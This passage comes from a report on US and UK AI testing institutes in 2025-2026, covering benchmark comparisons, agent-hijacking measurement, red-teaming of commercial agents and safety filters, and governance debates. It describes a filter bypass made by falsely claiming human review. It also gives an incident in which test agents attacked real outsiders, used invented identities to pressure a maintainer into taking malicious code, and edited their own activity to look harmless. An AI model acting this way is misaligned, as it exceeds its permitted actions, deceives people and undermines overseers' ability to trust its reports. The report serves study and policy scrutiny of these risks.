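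DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, nearly matched the American models on academic questions but trailed on practical work. In scores CAISI published that December, GPT-5 got 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and V3.1 got 89 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and V3.1 solved 40 percent. Despite DeepSeek's low list prices, GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average when the testers counted everything a model used to finish a task.

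The differences in safeguards were larger. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the answers for misleading claims that match Communist Party narratives. It announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these as the American models. The underlying rates were fairly low, since Ticong reports such claims in 5 percent of V3.1's answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

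### How testers measure agent hijacking

The center also tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. An agent takes in its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single body of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent may obey. This is called agent hijacking.

Testers measure agent hijacking by giving an agent a legitimate job, the user task, in a simulated workplace. They also plant a hidden instruction to do something harmful, the injection task, in the data the agent will read. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task, and the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which that happens. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how staff adapted AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university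 ETH Zurich. They fixed bugs and added injection tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending a tailored phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet.

Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of one set of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

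These rates depend heavily on the attacks the testers choose. In January 2025, before the renaming, the center published an experiment on agents running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted hijacking better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from the center and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks the red-teamers had not used while writing them. Repeating each of five attacks 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. So a low rate for an American model may mean only that nobody has yet attacked it seriously, and the twelvefold gap could shrink or grow with a different set of attacks.

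There is better evidence that the ranking itself is meaningful. In 2026 the center helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Attackers hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some than others, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. The center's post does not identify which models did worst.

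### Reception of the DeepSeek evaluation

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped the findings would win more bipartisan support for his effort to keep DeepSeek off government devices (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). The researchers more cautiously described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

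In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford attacked the evaluation as political. He pointed out that it contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on one's own computer sends nothing to China. He objected that the center had tested for Chinese political slant but not American, relied on private benchmarks that nobody else can check, and left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in how officials talk about weak safeguards.

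Hartford is right that a model that is easy to hijack is a different problem from a model that spies, and the Action Plan had asked the center to look for backdoors as well. His complaint about open models is only half right, because the center did include one, gpt-oss, which he himself calls very easy to jailbreak. But one open American model is too few to show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses come from its country of origin, its open weights, or a smaller budget for safety training. Outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks, but developers cannot train on them either.

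### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4

The center published its second, much shorter evaluation on December 12. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. The center used eight benchmarks and judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

The scores are more mixed than that. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 50.5 to V3.1's 36.7 on CVE-Bench, another test of hacking skill. It beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. When asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. The center reported no hijacking or jailbreaking results this time, so a company considering building on Kimi could not learn whether it shared DeepSeek's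 worst problems.

The third evaluation, on May 1, 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and was the most careful of the three. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and chose them before seeing any results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly. A selection of the results, in percent of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
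|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

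The overall score comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), or 50 percent when θ equals δ. The center found the values that best fit all its results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and converted them to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so it would succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

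V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the center estimated that Chinese models lagged by eight months. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. That reversed the cost finding officials had advertised in September, and it suggests the staff were willing to publish results unfavorable to American companies.

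The center stressed that V4 looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen than on the center's own. The scores do not show that DeepSeek trained V4 for the public tests, because V4 dropped 30 points between the public software test and the private one, PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini dropped 32. PortBench may just be harder and so separate strong models from weak ones more clearly.

Outside estimates of the lag were close to the center's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, and other estimates put it near seven. There was more disagreement about whether the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read the center's chart as showing a widening gap, but noted that an index from the independent firm Artificial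 Analysis showed a fairly steady one and said the center probably had its own political agenda.

A single lag figure also hides differences between fields, and cyberattack is the field that matters most for security. The center later began to report the cyber lag separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the Chinese model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, but its cyber ability matched that of one released only about four months earlier.

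In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter that cites the V4 evaluation and press coverage of the White House's move to rein in the center (described in a later section).

### Work on American products

The center's work on American models looked quite different. In July 2025 its staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two new security flaws that seemed useless at first because other protections blocked them. Combined with a hijacking attack, however, the flaws gave them a complete method of breaking in that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The center had early access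 to the product but found these flaws after its release.

The center and the UK institute worked with Anthropic to test its "constitutional classifiers," filters that detect and block attempts to jailbreak a model. They tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterward. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they found. The filter let a request through when testers falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than patching the one vulnerability. Anthropic had given the testers unprotected versions of its models, details of how the safeguards worked, and the filters' live scores.

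This is good evidence that government testing made products safer, but both accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day and chose what to include. Anthropic gave no success rates. Two weeks later the center published its own notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which is three short paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI also said that the center had been testing its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but neither OpenAI nor the center gave the results in these posts.

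### The 40 evaluations

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center's announcement of May 5, 2026, describes more than 40 evaluations as "completed." The trade publication MeriTalk reported the figure the same way at the time. Some later accounts refer to 40 published evaluations, which the announcement does not support.

By that date the center had published five full evaluations of particular models: the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and three evaluations of Chinese models. The 40 may not include those three, because NIST's phrase "such evaluations" refers to tests under agreements with developers, and the center has announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot. If they are excluded, the public has seen full reports on two of more than 40 evaluations, both from before Trump returned to office. NIST did not list the evaluations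 or explain what counts as one, so repeated tests of the same model may inflate the total.

The center's full reports after the renaming were only about Chinese models, though they included American models for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by far the highest hacking score in the V4 report. In 2024 the center had published a score of that kind to show what an American model might enable an attacker to do, but in 2026 it used the score to show how far China was behind.

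Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Developers often gave the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where the results may be classified too. Companies cooperate voluntarily and might stop sharing models if the center embarrassed them. But these reasons mostly justify withholding details. The two institutes did only that in 2024, when they published most of their scores and held back the British biology findings.

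The total of 40 supports Brad Carson's reading of the new name, while the published reports alone support Carvão and his colleagues' reading. Neither side can tell whether a bad result ever delayed an American release. NIST said the agreements were for information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements," which leaves any decision to delay a release with the company.

### Guidance and standards for agents

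The center also wrote guidance for other evaluators. One document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that they should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. This matters when scores are close. In the 2024 test of o1, the model led by only four of the center's 40 hacking challenges. If the challenges are treated as a random sample, each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so that lead could easily be luck. The V4 evaluation improved on this by reporting margins of error and using hundreds of hacking challenges. Another document, NIST AI 800-4, collects what practitioners told the center about monitoring AI systems after their release.

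By spring 2026 the center had started a standards initiative that aims to make AI agents secure, trusted enough for wide adoption, and able to work with one another. According to NIST, it also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate models for USAi, the agency's AI platform for government staff. None of this guidance binds developers, but purchasing is one of the few ways the government could attach consequences to test results without a new law.

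### Risks missing from the published tests

The three evaluations of Chinese models covered hacking ability, software engineering, science and mathematics, and at least one evaluation covered each of hijacking, jailbreaking, censorship and cost. In announcing them, the center reported no test of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The science benchmarks include some biology, but only as written questions. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 added a test of whether the model answers sensitive biology questions.

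The center published no test of loss of control either. Its work on agent hijacking is different because hijacking involves an outsider taking control of the agent, while loss of control concerns what a model does on its own. The 2024 test of how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could improve another AI model came closer, but none of the three later evaluations included a comparable task. The unpublished evaluations may have covered these dangers, since the agreements refer broadly to national security risks.

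## The UK institute and the international network, 2025 to 2026

In the year after it was renamed, the US center published no test of loss of control and no full report on an American model. The UK institute published both. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute, he promised that its work "won't change," and its record is the best evidence of whether it did.

### Money and research agenda

DSIT (2025), a plan for the science department's research spending up to 2030, cuts the institute's ordinary budget by about 9 percent in cash, from £66 million in the financial year that began in April 2025, two months after the renaming, to £60 million in each of the following four years. The department expected its total research budget, by contrast, to grow faster than inflation. According to a footnote, the institute's money is meant "to maintain current operations." The plan gives one figure for the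 whole institute, so it does not show whether as many researchers worked on loss of control as on crime.

A year later the Treasury was more generous. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, twice its planned annual budget. If the institute spends the money over the three years to March 2030, it will have about £100 million a year. The day before the announcement, the institute had published an investigation of one of its own tests, which had gone badly wrong in July.

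The Treasury also put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is a separate project, but it makes the government depend more on the goodwill of two companies whose models the institute tests.

Loss of control became a higher priority. In February 2025 Kyle had mentioned it as a future risk and announced no team for it. That October, when asked in the House of Lords about the institute's role, Baroness Lloyd of Effra listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the serious risks it studied, alongside cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse, but she did not list bias.

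The institute's grants also went first to security research and later to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend and respect the limits they set. A £5 million Challenge Fund, an early scheme under the new name, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on threats such as misuse of AI and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In February 2026 the institute (AISI) announced that it was funding 60 alignment projects through a scheme called the Alignment Project. The institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million.

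The institute also began testing models for misalignment, which is harder than testing their abilities because testers have to establish whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Anthropic models, including a then-unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran a fuller study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which they gave four frontier models the job of coding assistant inside an AI lab. They confirmed no attempts to sabotage safety research, though two of the Anthropic models often refused to engage with it.

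For the moderates, testing for deception and loss of control was the most valuable part of the British work, because the Action Plan had left both off its list of tests. It was also the least mature part, and the institute described alignment evaluations as "nascent." Passing a simulated test is weak reassurance if the model might have recognized that it was being tested.

### Results on hacking and persuasion

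The institute's clearest results concern hacking. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved 36 percent of the institute's "apprentice" challenges. In spring 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7, on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

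The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first scouting to complete takeover. It estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the average number of steps is probably the steadier measure.

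By May a newer version of Mythos had become the first model to pass all of the institute's attack simulations, according to a report by The Decoder listed in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos passes UK AI Safety Institute cyberattack simulations*. Tests cannot measure further improvement once a model passes all of them. In July the institute was trying out a new simulated network.

The institute also kept studying manipulation, which was on its 2023 list of subjects. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and Oxford University, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions would be, because people gave up money. In the same month, the institute released a benchmark in five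 languages that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

### The July 2026 test

On the morning of July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they then found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organizations on the open internet since July 25.

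The test compared two simulated networks, one old and one new. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on them in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorized. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

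In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

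To measure the most a model could do, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against misuse, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Evaluators had long asked for these conditions. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that half-hearted testing would miss abilities, and the European code of practice expects testers to have the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

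It found other causes as well. The task was very hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The error explains only part of the behavior, since the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The testers had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people because they did not think a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

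The institute said this was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The evidence came from a hacking test, a few months after the institute's dedicated alignment tests had found no confirmed sabotage. Evaluators may therefore learn about loss of control from tests they designed for other purposes, provided they read the transcripts.

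The institute also described the episode as a dangerous behavior surfacing "in a controlled evaluation," which is generous, because nobody had asked the person who stopped the worst attack to take part in the experiment. But the institute was open about its mistakes. It published its report on August 4, a week after the discovery, naming both developers and giving the counts for their models.

The institute now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also promised to check that tasks have a permitted solution, audit past tests for similar unnoticed behavior, and arrange an outside review by METR. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting such incidents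 afterward would not be enough. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

### Two investigations of the model

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

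The researchers then edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic found similar results when it replayed the attack from its middle and later stages. The model stopped on its own in 2 percent of the replays. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the targets were real people, and the model stopped in 5 percent of cases.

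Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." The institute's researchers asked their questions about harm separately from the runs in which the model could attack, so the figures do not show that the model was warned and continued every time. The institute also could not tell whether the model's reasoning caused the attack or merely justified what it was already doing.

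Newer Claude models attacked less often, and according to AISI (2026), they also stated more often that they were being tested. The two organizations disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists improved training and awareness of the evaluation as the possible reasons.

If training explains the improvement, then testing worked as the moderates hoped, because testers found a fault and the developer reduced it. If the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test, their scores are a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. Christiano bet in 2023 that strong warning signs would appear before a catastrophe. That bet is much less safe if models can tell when they are being tested.

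Awareness of a test can also mislead in the other direction, when a developer dismisses an attack because the model believed its victims were imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, and warned that invalid justifications could make it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

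### Access by consent

The institute can run such tests only because companies let it. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release, and no British law obliged Anthropic to act on the July findings.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the idea more cautiously that July. Ilott and Leung were still counting on a statutory basis for the institute that November. No such law had passed two years later.

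By October 2026 the UK government wanted to set an example for the world on AI rules but seemed divided over how strict they should be and which dangers they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In the middle of that month it tabled a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

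*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British protection. Ministers had not defined which harms and risks were acceptable. The government lacked statutory access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop. Most of these measures would give the 2024 testing program legal force. The committee also wanted controls on how companies train and use models internally. Few people had proposed such controls in 2024, but incidents in the summer of 2026 had made the idea hard to ignore.

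In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone.

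Reynolds has a point about leverage, since a company could walk away from Britain more easily than from the European Union. But Anthropic and OpenAI already give the institute their models, sometimes with the filters switched off, so a duty to do so would add little burden. It would matter most for a company that had never cooperated or that wanted to withhold a particular model. His position is compatible with the October clause only if ministers want a power to inspect in special cases and mean to leave routine testing voluntary.

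### The network's new name

The UK institute's standing rose abroad. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members set out to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced systems, and suggest solutions that would reduce harm, according to the network's mission statement (2024).

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security." All ten founding members remained, including the United States, but Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement describes the network's purpose as building shared scientific understanding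 and recognized ways to measure what advanced AI can do, and does not mention proposing solutions to risks. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, presented the work mainly as a way to build trust in AI.

The government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also suited Washington, since Lutnick had told the US center to secure American dominance of international standards and resist foreign regulation. A body that writes measurement methods fits those instructions better than one that recommends safety measures. The other members may have given up the word "safety" to keep the United States in the network, though nobody has confirmed this.

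The narrower subject did make agreement easier. The network's 2024 pilot exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 had shown that small differences in procedure could change a result, and the principles the members settled on in San Diego read like a response. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should:

- specify what they are testing for before they start;
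- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test;
- report how uncertain the results are;
- check transcripts for problems, even when resources are short;
- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

The members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning explicit theories of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. This is a large omission for the testing program, because without a risk model it is not obvious what score should count as dangerous. Karnofsky's tripwire was a risk model that specified an attacker, a budget and a weapon. The participants correctly pointed out that some useful tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk, but an institute meant to warn of catastrophe needs some tests that do.

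### New Delhi, Seoul and the Paris Call

The network's members planned to meet again in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. They intended to compare lessons, try the network's approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for measurement. The agenda did not include the shared thresholds for severe risk that 27 countries had agreed in Seoul in 2024 to develop.

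The network's members finished their first guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The document, meant for outside evaluators, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance, and keeping good records. It builds most notably on NIST's AI 800-2, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States thus kept much of its influence over the content after giving up leadership of the network.

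The guidance's four subjects do not include how to contain an agent during a test. Later that month, when the British institute was itself trying to get the best performance from its models, agents targeted strangers on the internet. The members had already chosen agent testing as the focus of their next guidance.

Individual members also published papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get past safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The French advice is the closest the network has come to an if-then commitment, but it is addressed to evaluators and does not bind the decision-maker.

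President Macron returned to AI safety, which his 2025 summit had sidelined. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

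The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when an outsider should test its models. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were also vague on that point, but they included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not keep below a threshold it had set. The best-known signers would have to change little to meet the testing clause, because OpenAI and Anthropic already work with both institutes and Microsoft has an agreement with the US center.

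The promise to share alerts is more useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute each reported that agents being tested had attacked outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed its incidents on July 30, two days after the UK institute discovered its own agents' attacks.

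## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the UK institute's simulated takeover of a company network in spring 2026, also led to a policy change in the United States. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, he signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

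### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human direction. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

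A list of flaws like these helps people who want to exploit them as well as people who want to fix them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it would offer models of this class widely only once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. This came close to the conditional commitment Karnofsky had described in 2024. But no American law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company chose the partners itself.

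Most of the evidence came from Anthropic. In a technical post, the company said it had published few details because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. Outsiders could therefore check only a small fraction of them, though the UK institute's tests independently supported the general claim. By June 2, Glasswing partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

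### The reaction in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

Lutnick had told the US center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," and Mythos demonstrated one when it found a 27-year-old security flaw in a working operating system. The flaw didn't need interpretation the way a score on a biology exam does, and a Treasury secretary could explain it to a banker.

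The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that agencies now wanted Mythos and that the White House was writing guidance to let them get around the designation. The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model, a step that the law firm Jones Walker dates to April 30. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) called this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, yet officials had not looked as hard at OpenAI's plans to widen access.

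By early May the White House was considering a more regular process, with a working group of executives and officials and a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). The White House cyber office was also working on a plan to have the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local agencies. A source told Axios that this plan predated the Mythos announcement (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026), so Mythos probably sped up a change that some officials already wanted.

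Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went furthest, suggesting on May 6 that companies might release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

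### The May 5 agreements

Meanwhile the US center expanded its voluntary testing, announcing agreements on May 5 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. As long as Google consented, its agreement partly filled the gap left when Biden's reporting requirement ended.

NIST said the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that both were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new agreements still allow tests for deception and loss of control.

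The center also had a new director, Chris Fall. The former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns had lasted only four days in the job before officials reportedly pushed him out.

### The draft Trump declined to sign

Several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted that role, according to a Washington Post account that Kahn summarizes. Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would postpone deciding what to do if testers judged a model dangerous.

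Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives beside him. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder the American lead over China.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March, had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but then argued against it in a call to the president. He reportedly warned that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the last hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive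 order* (2026). One of Axios' sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted."

Politico reported a more mundane reason, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays that report and prints the full draft. The explanations are compatible, but Trump gave only the one about China.

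Anthropic and OpenAI had both favored the voluntary system. Musk and OpenAI had swapped sides since the fight over California's SB 1047, which Musk supported and OpenAI opposed. Musk's xAI had agreed to government testing two weeks before he called Trump, which suggests that he objected to a White House process rather than to testing itself.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought the draft was about as modest as a federal measure could be. They acknowledged its drawbacks. It would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, a long time when, by one count, companies had recently released six models in three months, and it would have let officials influence who got access first. They still thought these drawbacks worth accepting, because without an order the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The block on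 Mythos three weeks earlier is a good example of what they feared.

Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had written to him that week, urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute published on May 22, 79 percent supported government testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns for such measures, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

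### What the signed order says

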